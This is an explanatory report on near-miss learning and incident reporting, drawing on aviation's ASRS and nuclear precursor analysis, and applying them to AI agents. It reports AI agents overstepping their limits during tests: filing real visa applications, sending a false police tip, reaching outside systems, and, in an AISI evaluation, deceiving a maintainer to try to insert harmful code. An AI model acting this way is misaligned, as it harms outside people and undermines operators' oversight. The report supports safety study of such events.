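# Near-Miss Learning, Iteration and Irreversible Failure in AI Deployment

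## Near misses, incidents and learning by trial

Near-miss learning means studying events that could have caused harm but did not, in order to prevent accidents. It is part of safety engineering, which tries to keep aircraft, reactors, hospitals and other dangerous operations from hurting people. A near miss can expose the same weakness as an accident without anyone being injured or killed. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews nine American industries with established incident reporting systems, including aviation, nuclear power, dams and pesticides.

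AI companies have come to the practice late. Their products now include agents, AI systems that pursue a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line. In 2026, several developers disclosed that agents in training or under test had acted on outside systems without authorisation. Companies and governments are still working out how to record such events. Wei and Heim found that, as of July 2025, there was no consensus on what counts as an AI "incident".

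### One event and its names

Suppose a pharmacy chain asks an AI agent to clear out old test data. The chain has two databases with nearly the same name. One is a disposable copy, and the other is live and holds customers' prescriptions. The agent tries to delete the live database by mistake, but the server rejects the command because the agent's account doesn't have permission to delete anything there. The agent then finds the disposable copy, deletes it, and reports that the task is complete.

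The case is invented but plausible. Wei and Heim's list of recent harms includes an AI system that accidentally deleted all of a company's code.

A *hazard* is a condition that could lead to harm. The pharmacy had one before the agent started work, because two names were easy to confuse and the agent could reach both. Wei and Heim add a stage between the hazard and the event, called a situation, in which the hazard has met an outside environment, as it does when someone gives the agent this task. The rejected command is a *near miss*, an event that could have caused harm but did not, either because a safeguard worked or by luck.

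Safety engineers call such a safeguard a *barrier*, meaning something that must fail before a hazard becomes harm. If an administrator withheld the permission on purpose, the pharmacy had a barrier and it held. The log does not show whether that was the case. The administrator may never have got round to granting the permission, in which case the pharmacy was lucky and the next agent may well have it.

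An *incident* is an unwanted event serious enough for someone to record and examine, whether or not it causes harm. Laws define the word more narrowly. The rejected command becomes an incident if the chain records and examines it. It would also be an incident if the deletion went through and staff restored the data from a backup within the hour. An *accident* causes serious harm. It would be an accident if the deletion went through, the backup was unreadable, and patients went without their medicines.

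A *precursor* is an event that completes part of the sequence leading to an accident. The rejected command is both a precursor and a near miss, because the agent had already reached the live database, mistaken it for the copy and acted on the mistake. A backup job that failed overnight a month earlier is also a precursor, but few people would call it a near miss, because it could not have hurt anybody on its own.

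### Five steps, and what breaks them

The rejected command leads to improvement at the pharmacy only if someone notices it, reports it, investigates it, changes something, and checks that the change worked. *Designing System Reforms*, a study of how organisations turn incident data into prevention, describes learning as a chain in which a failure at any step affects the result. It uses a version of the chain by Jacobsson, Ek and Akselsson that starts with the report. For AI agents, it makes sense to treat noticing as a separate step, because an agent can do a great deal with nobody watching.

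The agent at the pharmacy reported success, so nobody had a reason to open the log. People mostly notice outcomes. *Incident reporting systems* compared two divisions of a hospital and found that staff in general internal medicine mainly noticed events with a visible result, such as falls and medication errors. Staff in the obstetric and neonatal division, who were used to reporting without fear of punishment, also noticed near misses.

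With agents, even an outcome can escape attention if it lands outside the company. In July 2026 a model belonging to Anthropic, one of the frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models), sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, recounts that Anthropic detected the tip in late September and that the police heard of it in early October. The time between an event and the moment the responsible organisation notices it is the *detection delay*. In this case it was 72 days, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*

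Even if an engineer at the pharmacy reads the log, she may keep quiet for fear of blame. Wei and Heim point out that the prospect of a fine can also silence a whole company. If she does report the incident, she may get no answer, since a deletion that deleted nothing would probably seem minor. The hospital managers interviewed for *Acting between guidelines and reality* wanted to analyse every report, but they received too many and left those they judged minor unattended.

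*Closing investigations*, an analysis of national policy on serious incidents in the English health system, argues that rigid deadlines push staff to close cases instead of learning from them. AI adds a technical difficulty because a system may produce different outputs under similar conditions, so an investigator may be unable to reproduce the mistake. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a May 2026 government workshop raised this problem.

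Investigating an incident may leave staff no time to act on the findings. Staff interviewed for *Understanding adverse incident responses in mental health care* described investigation as an "industry" that used up the time and money needed to put its lessons into practice, and one called it a tick-box exercise.

A change can also fail without anyone noticing. If the pharmacy renames its databases, someone still has to check some weeks later whether agents now choose the right one. *Improving Safety Performance of Construction Workers through Learning from Incidents* warns that spreading the news of an incident does not always change unsafe practice, and that organisations must monitor whether their remedies work. The paper says that most accidents closely resemble earlier ones, and gives the example of repeated accidents at a development project in Hong Kong.

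Much of this evidence comes from interviews and case studies in hospitals, which show how learning from incidents breaks down but give little indication of how often. The idea that it will break down at the same points in AI companies is a guess, though overloaded managers and unread logs seem likely to be problems there too.

### Where deployment begins

In this report, deployment includes use inside the company that developed an AI system, as well as the usual sense of release to customers. The broader definition is needed for agents because a developer's staff may use an unreleased model on the company's own code and data. If the agent wrongly deletes a database there, the loss is as permanent as it would be at a customer's company.

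Training and testing can also cause harm outside the developer's own systems. Developers run agents in test environments meant to isolate them from outside systems, but the isolation sometimes fails. Hoefer describes a test in which Anthropic asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy did not load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August 2026. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems.

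This was one of many such incidents. The TechRadar article, by an executive of the security firm Mitiga, counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions in training or evaluation that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026. In about half, the actions reached an outside party, among them Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and the Australian government's Medicare portal. The executive puts the true number of events above 80. That figure is his own, and his company sells protection against such incidents, but even the disclosed cases are enough to undermine the assumption that mistakes made in testing are harmless. In some of Anthropic's cases, according to the article, a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left the test machines connected to the live internet, while the models had been told that they were in an offline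 simulation.

### When the agent is the source

In October 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and National Security Agency (NSA) gave this kind of event an official name. The definitions appear in their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices aimed mainly at organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The agencies write "SI", for "super intelligence", instead of "AI" because of a recent executive order on official terminology, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains.

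A *control incident*, in their definition, happens when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise policies, controls or security measures. The operator must have imposed these, explicitly or implicitly, to define the task's scope or ensure human oversight. The actions may occur during development, evaluation or use, and they count whether or not they affect anyone outside. A *control near miss* is an occurrence that did not result in a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so".

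These definitions don't classify events by how much harm they cause. The visa applications did little reported damage, but Hoefer thinks they look much like a control incident because the model left the practice environment for a live government process. The pharmacy's rejected command is harder to classify. The permission check blocked it, which suggests a control near miss. But if the operator had written "touch only the test copy", the agent would have broken that policy by issuing the command, and whether a breach without effect "compromises" a policy is a matter of judgement.

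"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversary directed the action. An attacker can hide commands in a web page or file that the agent will read (prompt injection), or secretly build bad behaviour into a model for later use (backdooring). In both cases, the agencies treat what the agent then does as instructed, and so not as the primary cause of a control incident.

Their reasoning rests on a contrast with ordinary cybersecurity incidents, which target a system or its information. In a control incident, the AI system is the source. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of NIST slides from May 2026, had already separated attacks on AI systems from harm that AI systems cause through misuse or malfunction. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review reduce the test to whether the agent itself departed from its mandate.

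The distinction is useful because the two cases need different fixes. If a stranger planted the delete command in one of the pharmacy's files, the chain needs to find out how it got there. If nobody did, the questions are how the developer trained the agent, what the chain told it to do, and what it could access. Mitiga's executive still calls the exclusion a blind spot. A company that has lost its data is no better off if the agent was tricked, and it may take a full investigation to find out whether it was.

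### Learning from error, or working without it

All five steps of the loop assume that the organisation survives the event and can put things right. Risk researchers have disagreed for decades about how far to rely on that assumption.

Aaron Wildavsky, an American political scientist, defended trial and error. On 1 April 1979, four days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, he wrote to the editor of *American Scientist* to defend his article arguing that taking no risks was the greatest risk of all. In *Trial Without Error*, Wildavsky (1979) insisted that a trial without error is no trial at all. He granted that learning from experience has serious drawbacks, but argued that trying to anticipate everything does too.

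Wildavsky made the fuller argument in *Searching for Safety* (1988). Many dangers of a new technology are unknown until people use it, so designers cannot remove them all in advance. Small trials reveal some of these dangers while the damage is still small. A rule that forbids any trial until its safety is certain prevents people from learning this way, and from gaining whatever protection the technology would have offered. Wildavsky preferred a strategy he called resilience, which meant learning from error how to bounce back in better shape. He thought it was usually better than prevention, but agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm.

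In the mid-1980s, Todd La Porte and his colleagues at Berkeley began to study hazardous organisations that could not rely on learning from their errors. *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organizations Project* (Bourrier, 2011) recounts the group's history. The group had noticed that some of these organisations did far better than expected, and that the literature had no account of organisations that must never fail because a single error might destroy the whole industry. They rejected the notion that trial and error is the best way to manage risk. A recollection quoted in *Organizing for Reliability* describes the early fascination with groups in which "the first error was the last trial".

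La Porte's group began by studying the American air traffic control system, the power operations of the Pacific Gas and Electric Company, and peacetime flying from two Navy aircraft carriers. They later added the nuclear plant at Diablo Canyon. They called these high-reliability organisations, meaning only organisations from which society demands failure-free operation. The founders never counted even NASA, but Bourrier complains that people now apply the label to almost any organisation with a dangerous job.

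The researchers chose organisations that already performed well and never set out to test a large sample, so their studies describe how such places work but don't show that the same habits would make another place safe. Charles Perrow, the sociologist behind the rival theory that complex, tightly coupled systems will have accidents as a normal part of operating, suspected the researchers of getting too close to the people they observed. La Porte denied that the two theories were rivals.

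La Porte's disagreement with Wildavsky is also less complete than it looks. Bourrier traces some of today's voluntary error-reporting systems, at least indirectly, to the Berkeley research. People who cannot risk a large error have good reason to collect small ones, including near misses. The pharmacy's manager can follow Wildavsky by letting the agent make mistakes on the disposable copy, and still follow La Porte by not experimenting on the only set of prescriptions. The manager then has to decide in advance which of the agent's possible errors the organisation can safely learn from, perhaps without knowing whether the backup works.

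## How a near-miss reporting system works

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has collected reports of small errors in American aviation since 1976. Anyone who works or flies in US airspace can confidentially report something unsafe. Designers of reporting systems for other industries, and recently for AI, often start from ASRS.

### A warning that stayed inside one airline

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, through cloud and turbulence. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended to 1,800 feet before reaching the part of the approach where that altitude was safe. The Boeing 727 hit a ridge about 25 nautical miles west of the airport, and all 92 people aboard died.

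Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. NASA's *ASRS*, a paper from about 2002 arguing for confidential reporting, recounts that the pilots discovered their error after landing and reported it to United's new internal programme. The programme sent a warning to all United pilots, but TWA's pilots never received it.

According to NASA, no channel existed to carry the warning beyond United. Linda Connell, who directed ASRS until 2018, gave a different account in *Safety through confidentiality*, an interview with the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA). She recalled that United had told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US civil aviation, but that the FAA did not know what to do with the information. In both accounts, the crew noticed and reported the error, but the warning did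 not reach other pilots.

The FAA opened its own reporting programme in spring 1975. Connell said it received no reports in its first six months. The pilots' union told the FAA that it could not receive the reports itself, because pilots would be admitting mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences. The FAA therefore asked NASA to take over. NASA had no power to punish pilots and wanted the reports for its research on human error. ASRS began work on 15 April 1976. Connell's account may be slightly simplified, because the FAA had signed its agreement with NASA by August 1975, less than four months after opening its own programme. But NASA's paper also says that the FAA expected its enforcement role to discourage reporting.

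### What happens to one report

NASA's *Expect the Unexpected* (2026), an issue of the ASRS newsletter, describes a typical near miss. The pilot of a small private aircraft was accelerating for take-off at a quiet airfield when he saw a white pickup truck on the runway ahead. He had no room to stop, so he lifted off without knowing how much clearance he had. An airport employee had allowed someone to drive onto the runway to look for a hubcap.

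A pilot can report an event like this online or by post, which NASA estimates takes about half an hour. Controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and drone operators have separate forms. Each form has an identification strip at the top for the reporter's name and contact details. NASA date-stamps the strip and later returns it as a receipt.

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes the steps in between. Two analysts screen each report within five working days. The staff, mostly experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, group reports of the same event, select those that deserve full analysis, and may telephone a reporter to clarify the account. They have to call before NASA returns the strip, because it normally keeps no copy. NASA eventually destroys the original report too. The analysts also remove any detail that could identify someone, so the pickup report refers to "Runway XX" and many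 others refer to "Airport ZZZ".

If a report describes a continuing hazard, NASA sends an alert to whoever has the authority to deal with it. Urgent hazards go out as Alert Bulletins and the rest as For Your Information notices, and NASA discusses some of both with the FAA in a monthly teleconference. NASA cannot order anyone to fix a hazard. In 2023 it passed on a concern about taxiway markings at the Los Angeles airport. The airport replied that the area met the standards, but that it would enlarge and move the painted X anyway. Earlier, pilots had complained that mirrors at an FAA-approved solar power plant in the California desert were blinding them. NASA issued an alert, the complaints also reached the California Energy Commission, and the plant eventually repositioned its mirrors.

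Few reports lead to an alert or reach the public database. In April 2026 NASA received 9,881 reports and issued 52 alerts, or about one for every 190 reports. AOPA said in 2018 that about 7% of reports reach the public database. According to an InvestigateWest article written while Connell still ran the system, analysts processed 20% of reports in full. Connell said the staff had to be selective because funding had been flat since 1997 while the number of reports kept breaking records.

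### What the reporter gets in return

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the terms. Except in cases of crimes and accidents, the FAA promises not to ask NASA for reports or for anything that would reveal who sent them, and not to use the reports in enforcement. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board and the FAA, with the reporter's name included in both cases.

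The FAA may still learn of a violation some other way, for instance from a controller who watched it happen. It can then investigate and formally find the pilot at fault. But it will impose no fine and no licence suspension if:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime, no accident and no sign that the person lacks the competence or qualifications for the job;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation in an enforcement case during the previous five years;
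- the person can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

The returned strip is the pilot's proof of having filed a report. The finding of a violation stays on the pilot's record even when the penalty is waived, so in practice a pilot can use the waiver about once every five years. Air traffic controllers have a separate arrangement.

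The waiver cannot be the only reason people write in, because about 42% of reports involve no broken rule, according to AOPA. Reporters also seem to have good reason to trust the promise of confidentiality, since the FAA states that nobody has breached it under NASA's management.

### Counting reports

ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) gives a usual figure of more than 10,000 a month and a total of over 2.3 million, although the same newsletter lists only 8,846 for February 2026.

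Most of these reports now reach NASA through airlines' internal reporting programmes rather than directly from the person involved. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, filed in 2025 to renew permission to collect the reports, gives an upper estimate of 126,000 aviation reports a year, of which airlines would forward 107,100, or 85%. Airlines had no such channel in 1974, when United's warning reached only its own pilots.

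The figures are much less useful as a measure of safety. Reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic, and were back to 106,087 by 2023. AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’* reports that NASA saw the surge as a sign of a healthy safety culture. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* instead treated a fall in reports to its own programme for charter operators as an encouraging sign that safety measures were working. Either reading may be right, but if both a rise and a fall can be good news, the count alone is weak evidence of safety. The foundation's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) conceded that fewer people might simply be taking part. And if Connell's memory is right, the FAA's own programme counted no near misses in the months after a crash that killed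 92 people.

NASA's 2002 paper warns that voluntary reports are not a representative sample of the events behind them. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, an entry on the aviation safety reference site SKYbrary, says people often make the mistake of treating them as one. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* also tells users that NASA does not check whether the reports are true. The pickup report is a good reason to ask who can let a vehicle onto that runway, but it doesn't help estimate how often trucks get in the way of aircraft.

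The share of events that go unreported varies widely. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the FAA learns of 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. But a bird strike often leaves a mark on the aircraft, unlike a misheard clearance. Fear also affects reporting. Wei and Heim cite a survey of healthcare providers in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report an incident if the law kept the report out of court. People do not always do what they say in surveys, but the answer suggests that many doctors were keeping incidents to themselves.

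### Why hospitals get less from their reports

Hospitals also collect large numbers of reports about events that hurt nobody. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported incidents caused no harm, 18% minor or temporary harm, and fewer than 1% major harm. Yet many of these reports lead to little change, partly because managers have too many to analyse.

ASRS doesn't act on most of its reports either. The difference may lie in who sorts them. NASA pays specialists whose main job is to read reports, and each alert goes to somebody who can act on it. A hospital manager may have to read the reports and find money for a remedy while running the department. ASRS also tells people what came of their reports, through a newsletter that gets over 1.5 million reads a year. NASA's 2002 paper treats this feedback as far more important than efficient collection, because people keep reporting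 when they can see that somebody uses their reports.

NASA admits that no one can know how many accidents ASRS has prevented. Its best evidence of the system's effect is a list of changes to which reports contributed. One is the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from non-essential activity during critical phases of flight. Another is the wording controllers use to clear an aircraft for an approach while keeping it at its assigned altitude, which is the point the TWA crew misunderstood.

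### Seven choices in designing a system

Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. From these and the wider literature, they drew seven dimensions on which such systems differ. ASRS falls on these dimensions as follows.

| Dimension | Options | ASRS |
|---|---|---|
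| Policy goal | Learning, or accountability for harm | Learning |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, employees, companies, outsiders, government bodies | Anyone in aviation, to NASA |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights, security | Safety |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, situation, near miss, harm event | Hazards and near misses; accidents go elsewhere |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary |
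| Anonymity | Open, confidential, anonymous | Confidential, then anonymous once the strip goes back |
| Action after a report | Sharing, public disclosure, audit, regulatory action | Alerts, newsletter, public database |

The first choice in designing a near-miss reporting system is whether it should hold companies to account or support learning, and this shapes most of the other choices. Holding companies to account requires names and penalties, which discourage the frank reports that learning depends on. Wei and Heim found that few systems try to do both, and they suggest building separate ones.

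Mandatory systems usually cover serious harm, such as deaths, which is hard to hide and which the public has a strong claim to know about. They can change behaviour. One study in Wei and Heim's review found that when American states made companies report cybersecurity incidents to the state attorney general, consumer complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average. But companies look for the limits of a legal duty to report. When some states exempted thefts of encrypted data, companies did not report these thefts even if the thief had also taken the decryption key. Carmakers, faced with vague rules on which documents about defects they had to hand over, denied that the defects existed or were related to safety. Some firms keep fewer records for fear that they will be used against them in court.

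A legal duty to report works even less well for near misses. The regulator often has no way to discover an event that hurt nobody, so it cannot easily punish people for not reporting it. If it sets the reporting threshold low enough to include such events, it may receive more trivial reports than it can handle. Voluntary, confidential systems collect at least some near-miss reports by making it safe for people to come forward. However, nobody knows which events go unreported, and some people who made mistakes escape a penalty. Most of the nine industries run more than one kind of system. Aviation, for example, has a mandatory system for accidents alongside ASRS.

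Wei and Heim chose industries with well-established reporting and did not measure which designs reduce accidents. The experience of rail is a reason not to simply copy the best-known design, ASRS. NASA runs a Confidential Close Call Reporting System for American railways on the same model, but as of 2022 only 23 of some 800 railway companies had joined, and some later withdrew because they thought it ineffective. In a 2025 filing, NASA estimated 4,000 rail reports a year, compared with 126,000 from aviation.

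The gap may be partly due to a difference in who is protected. A pilot can report to NASA without her airline's approval and still be covered by the FAA's promise. In rail, the protection comes from an agreement between the company and the regulator, so employees are covered only if their company has signed.

### From cockpits to AI developers

In 2023 Kris Shrishak, a senior fellow at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, proposed a near-miss reporting system for AI. Developers and the organisations that use their systems would report near misses voluntarily and in confidence, without being punished, much as pilots do. He objected that existing catalogues of AI incidents rely on media reports, which come too late to prevent anything.

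The AI Incident Database is the best known of these catalogues. Members of the public submit alleged incidents, and editors filter them before publication. The database has made AI harms easier to study, but Wei and Heim found that such databases often lack the details needed for learning and have little support from industry. Most of the leading contributors came from civil society.

A journalist usually needs a victim, a document or a leak, and a near miss may provide none of them. No newspaper would hear about the pharmacy agent whose delete command the server rejected. In about half of the cases that developers disclosed in 2026, the agent affected nobody outside the company, so nobody outside could report it.

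Shrishak's proposal would reveal that hidden half only if developers know about it. The pilot who cleared the pickup knew at once that he'd had a near miss. An AI developer may learn what its agent did only from the logs, or from a stranger whose system the agent entered. That can take months, as it did with the false tip to the Philadelphia police. The FAA's ten-day limit would still work, because it can run from when the reporter knew or should have known about the near miss. But people would argue over when a company "should have known" about a line in a log that nobody had read. To report such cases on a confidential form, a developer would first have to search its logs routinely for near misses.

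Aviation also benefits from shared procedures. TWA and United flew the same approach to Dulles and spoke to the same controllers, so one change of wording could protect every airline. AI developers train different models and connect them to different tools, so one company's fix for its agent may be useless to another. Some weaknesses do look common to the industry, though. Several developers have had agents reach outside systems from test environments, and a warning to check whether a test machine can reach the internet would help all of them. An AI reporting system modelled on ASRS would probably be better at warning developers about hazards like this than at sharing fixes for a particular model.

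Wei and Heim doubt that the FAA's voluntary programmes are the right model for AI. Competing AI developers have been reluctant to share technical details that others might need in order to learn. Labour unions, which help run some of the FAA's other reporting programmes, barely exist in the AI industry. The close cooperation that makes aviation reporting work could leave an AI regulator too friendly with the companies it oversees. General-purpose AI can cause harm in almost any line of business, so the evidence may be scattered among people who don't know of each other.

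In that respect AI resembles pesticides more than aircraft. Farm workers, doctors, poison control centres and laboratories may each see part of the harm from a pesticide, and American agencies take reports from all of them. A similar system for AI agents would have a channel for the website owner or police department affected by an agent's actions, and a confidential one for engineers. Laws in the European Union and California already provide for some reporting of serious incidents, but near-miss reporting would still be largely voluntary.

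Confidentiality would be harder to provide for AI developers. NASA can hide a pilot's identity by deleting the name of the airport, because the United States has thousands of airports. There are only a few frontier developers, and a competitor who reads a detailed account of an agent escaping from a test environment might well guess whose agent it was. NASA could remove more detail to prevent that, but other developers would need that detail to find the same weakness in their own systems.

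## What near misses and accident-free running reveal about risk

Near-miss reports help judge risk only if someone can tell which events came close to disaster. The oldest method is to count the events. Herbert Heinrich of the Travelers Insurance Company gave the best-known version in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931). He estimated that of 330 similar workplace accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Safety trainers often draw these numbers as a pyramid with the major injury at the top.

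The ratio contains a sound idea. If workers slip on the same oily floor 330 times, luck largely decides who is unhurt and who breaks a hip, so cleaning the floor prevents both the harmless falls and the serious ones. But minor and major injuries often have different causes, and many managers wrongly took the pyramid to mean that any reduction in minor injuries would bring a matching reduction in major ones. A refinery can prevent most of its cuts and sprains with gloves and handrails, but these won't stop a tank from overflowing.

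Fred Manuele, a safety consultant, reviewed Heinrich's work in 2011 and reported that the original records had disappeared, so nobody could check the ratio. He also cited insurance figures in which small injury claims had fallen much faster than large ones, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed ratio.

### Low injury rates at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a unit after maintenance. They pumped far too much liquid into a distillation tower while a faulty instrument showed the level falling. Liquid spilled from a vent stack and formed a cloud of flammable vapour, which exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

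In its final report, published in 2007, the US Chemical Safety Board found that the refinery had the lowest injury rate in its history in 2004, although three workers died in major accidents there that year. A separate panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, concluded that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence that its industrial processes were safe.

Better warnings were available. The Board found eight earlier releases of flammable vapour from the same stack between 1994 and 2004. In most start-ups over the previous five years, operators had also let the liquid in the tower rise too high. These events were precursors of the explosion, but managers did not investigate the start-ups as near misses, perhaps because each had ended well.

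An AI developer could repeat BP's mistake by counting its agents' small errors, such as misread file names, and treating a fall in the count as a sign that the agents are less likely to attack an outside system. The error count and the likelihood of an attack may be unrelated. A more capable agent might well make fewer small errors and also be better at escaping a test environment.

### How close did it come?

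Analysts at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimate how close each event came to damaging a reactor's core, the part that holds the fuel. A review committee recommended this programme in 1978, and the NRC set it up in the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island.

The programme depends on nearly complete reporting. American nuclear plants must by law report any failure of a safety function, and the NRC keeps resident inspectors at every plant. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, describes compliance as "virtually absolute". According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), plants filed 165 reports in 2024. Reviewers discarded 141 after a first screening and examined the other 24, of which nine turned out to be precursors. A tenth precursor came from an inspection finding about an emergency generator,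 for which the plant had filed no report.

For a detailed analysis, the analysts start with a computer model of the plant concerned. They mark the equipment that failed as failed, then calculate the chance that everything else standing between the event and core damage would have failed too. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) distinguishes two calculations:

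- If something set an accident sequence going, such as a loss of outside power, the analysts calculate the probability of core damage given that it happened.
- If a plant finds broken safety equipment but nothing has called on it, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted.

The NRC generally counts an event as a precursor if the probability that it would lead to core damage is at least one in a million, and as a "significant" precursor if that probability is at least one in a thousand. The most serious precursor on the NRC's list happened at Browns Ferry in Alabama in 1975. An engineer who was using a candle to look for air leaks started a fire, which disabled all the emergency core cooling systems of one reactor. The reactor avoided core damage, but the NRC puts the probability of such damage at 0.4.

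Risk also depends on whether failures overlap in time. In one of the NRC's examples, a test shows that a pump has been out of action for three months. A second pump has also been out for three months, and the two periods overlap by six weeks. Analysts treat those six weeks, when the plant had neither pump, as more dangerous and assess them separately from the remaining weeks. They may still miss some overlaps, because they search at most a year of other reports and plants usually don't have to report the failure of one unit among several.

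Analysts can estimate a whole industry's accident rate by adding up the conditional probabilities and dividing by the operating time. Reviewers for the first study, which covered 1969 to 1979, found 169 precursors in about 19,400 reports. Sattison gives the resulting estimate as 2.3 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years, or about one every 435 years for a single reactor. The industry had only one such accident in those eleven years, at Three Mile Island, and one accident is a very poor basis for estimating a rate.

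The same method produced an estimate about 14 times lower for 1980 and 1981, after the NRC had ordered many changes at the plants. Sattison attributes the drop to more reliable systems and extra protection. He also warns against inferring an overall trend from the later reports, because the NRC kept changing its models and its rules for selecting events.

### An example with three barriers

The same calculation works for the pharmacy agent that tries to delete the wrong database. Suppose that three barriers stand between a mistaken command and the permanent loss of the prescriptions:

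- a permission check, which wrongly lets through 1 command in 10;
- an employee who has to confirm the deletion, and who misses 1 mistake in 20;
- a backup, which is unreadable 1 time in 50.

If the barriers fail independently, the chance that a mistaken command gets past all three is 1/10 × 1/20 × 1/50, or 1 in 10,000. Suppose the agent issues 23 mistaken commands in a year and none does lasting harm. For each command, the analyst sets the probability of failure to 1 for every barrier that failed. The other barriers keep their usual probability of failure, even if they worked that time, because they might not work next time.

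| What happened | Times in the year | Chance of an accident each time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The permission check blocked the command | 20 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.002 |
| The check failed and the employee stopped it | 2 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.002 |
| Both failed and the backup worked | 1 | 1 in 50 | 0.020 |
| All mistaken commands | 23 | | 0.024 |

The result is 0.024 accidents a year, or about one every 42 years. A single event accounts for five-sixths of that rate. Risk is similarly uneven across real precursors. The NRC recorded 74 between 2015 and 2024, and two of them, both losses of outside power, made up about 65% of the total risk. A simple count of events would give those two no more weight than any of the other 72.

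The total is better for comparing events than for predicting accidents. Averaged over many years, the method in this example would give nearly four times the true accident rate, because it counts the danger of the same accident sequence again at every barrier. It also depends on the failure rates the analyst puts in. Three commands reached the employee, who missed one. That could be bad luck, but could also mean the employee misses far more than 1 mistake in 20.

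A more serious problem is that barriers may fail for the same reason. The pharmacy's two databases have nearly identical names. The administrator may confuse them when setting permissions, the employee may confuse them when confirming the deletion, and whoever set up the backup may have copied the wrong one. If this confusion makes all three barriers fail for 1 mistaken command in 200, the chance that a mistaken command causes an accident is at least 1 in 200, 50 times the earlier figure. Checking each barrier separately would not reveal this, since each could still have the failure rate the pharmacy assumed.

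Nuclear plants have had failures in which the same problem disabled both safety equipment and its backup. At Kewaunee in Wisconsin in 1975, resin beads leaked from a water treatment system into the tank that supplied the emergency feedwater pumps. The beads clogged the strainers of both electric pumps and their steam-driven backup. At Salem in New Jersey in 1983, both of the breakers that should have shut the reactor down automatically stuck twice, three days apart, because of the same fault in their latches. Operators shut the reactor down by hand.

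### Ten runs out of 122

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had a serious incident during one of its own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network, which agents attempted 122 times using seven models. AISI gave the agents open access to the internet so that they could download tools. It also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the most that the models could do. AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions by agents against real people and organisations, across 10 of the runs.

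In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code into an open-source project and used deception to seek a maintainer's approval, but the maintainer refused. On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic leaving its systems and stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI has found no evidence of resulting harm. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI called the attempt its clearest example of an agent using sustained and potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

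Few barriers remained. AISI had deliberately turned off the filters and opened the network. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. No system monitored the runs in real time, and the general security monitoring detected the traffic only after the agent had begun to act. That left a human maintainer to stop the harmful code, and the maintainer rejected it. AISI admits that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people's vigilance.

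How serious a precursor this was depends mainly on how often a maintainer in that position would be deceived. A rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean the barrier was strong, while 1 in 5 would mean the project's users were lucky. Nobody has measured that rate. The NRC has decades of test results for pumps and valves, but AI developers don't yet have comparable data. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found no widely adopted system for near-miss surveillance in AI.

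The agent also tried to influence AI coding tools that the project's maintainers might be using. If maintainers leave the checking to such tools, a trick that fools a tool in one project may fool it wherever else it is used, so failures across projects could again share a cause.

Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%. If every run had the same independent chance of going wrong, the 95% confidence interval for that chance would be about 4.5% to 14.4%. But the rate varied widely between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs, out of its 43 (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for one out of 35 (3%). The other five models showed none of this behaviour in 44 runs combined. The 8.2% therefore depends heavily on how many runs AISI gave each model.

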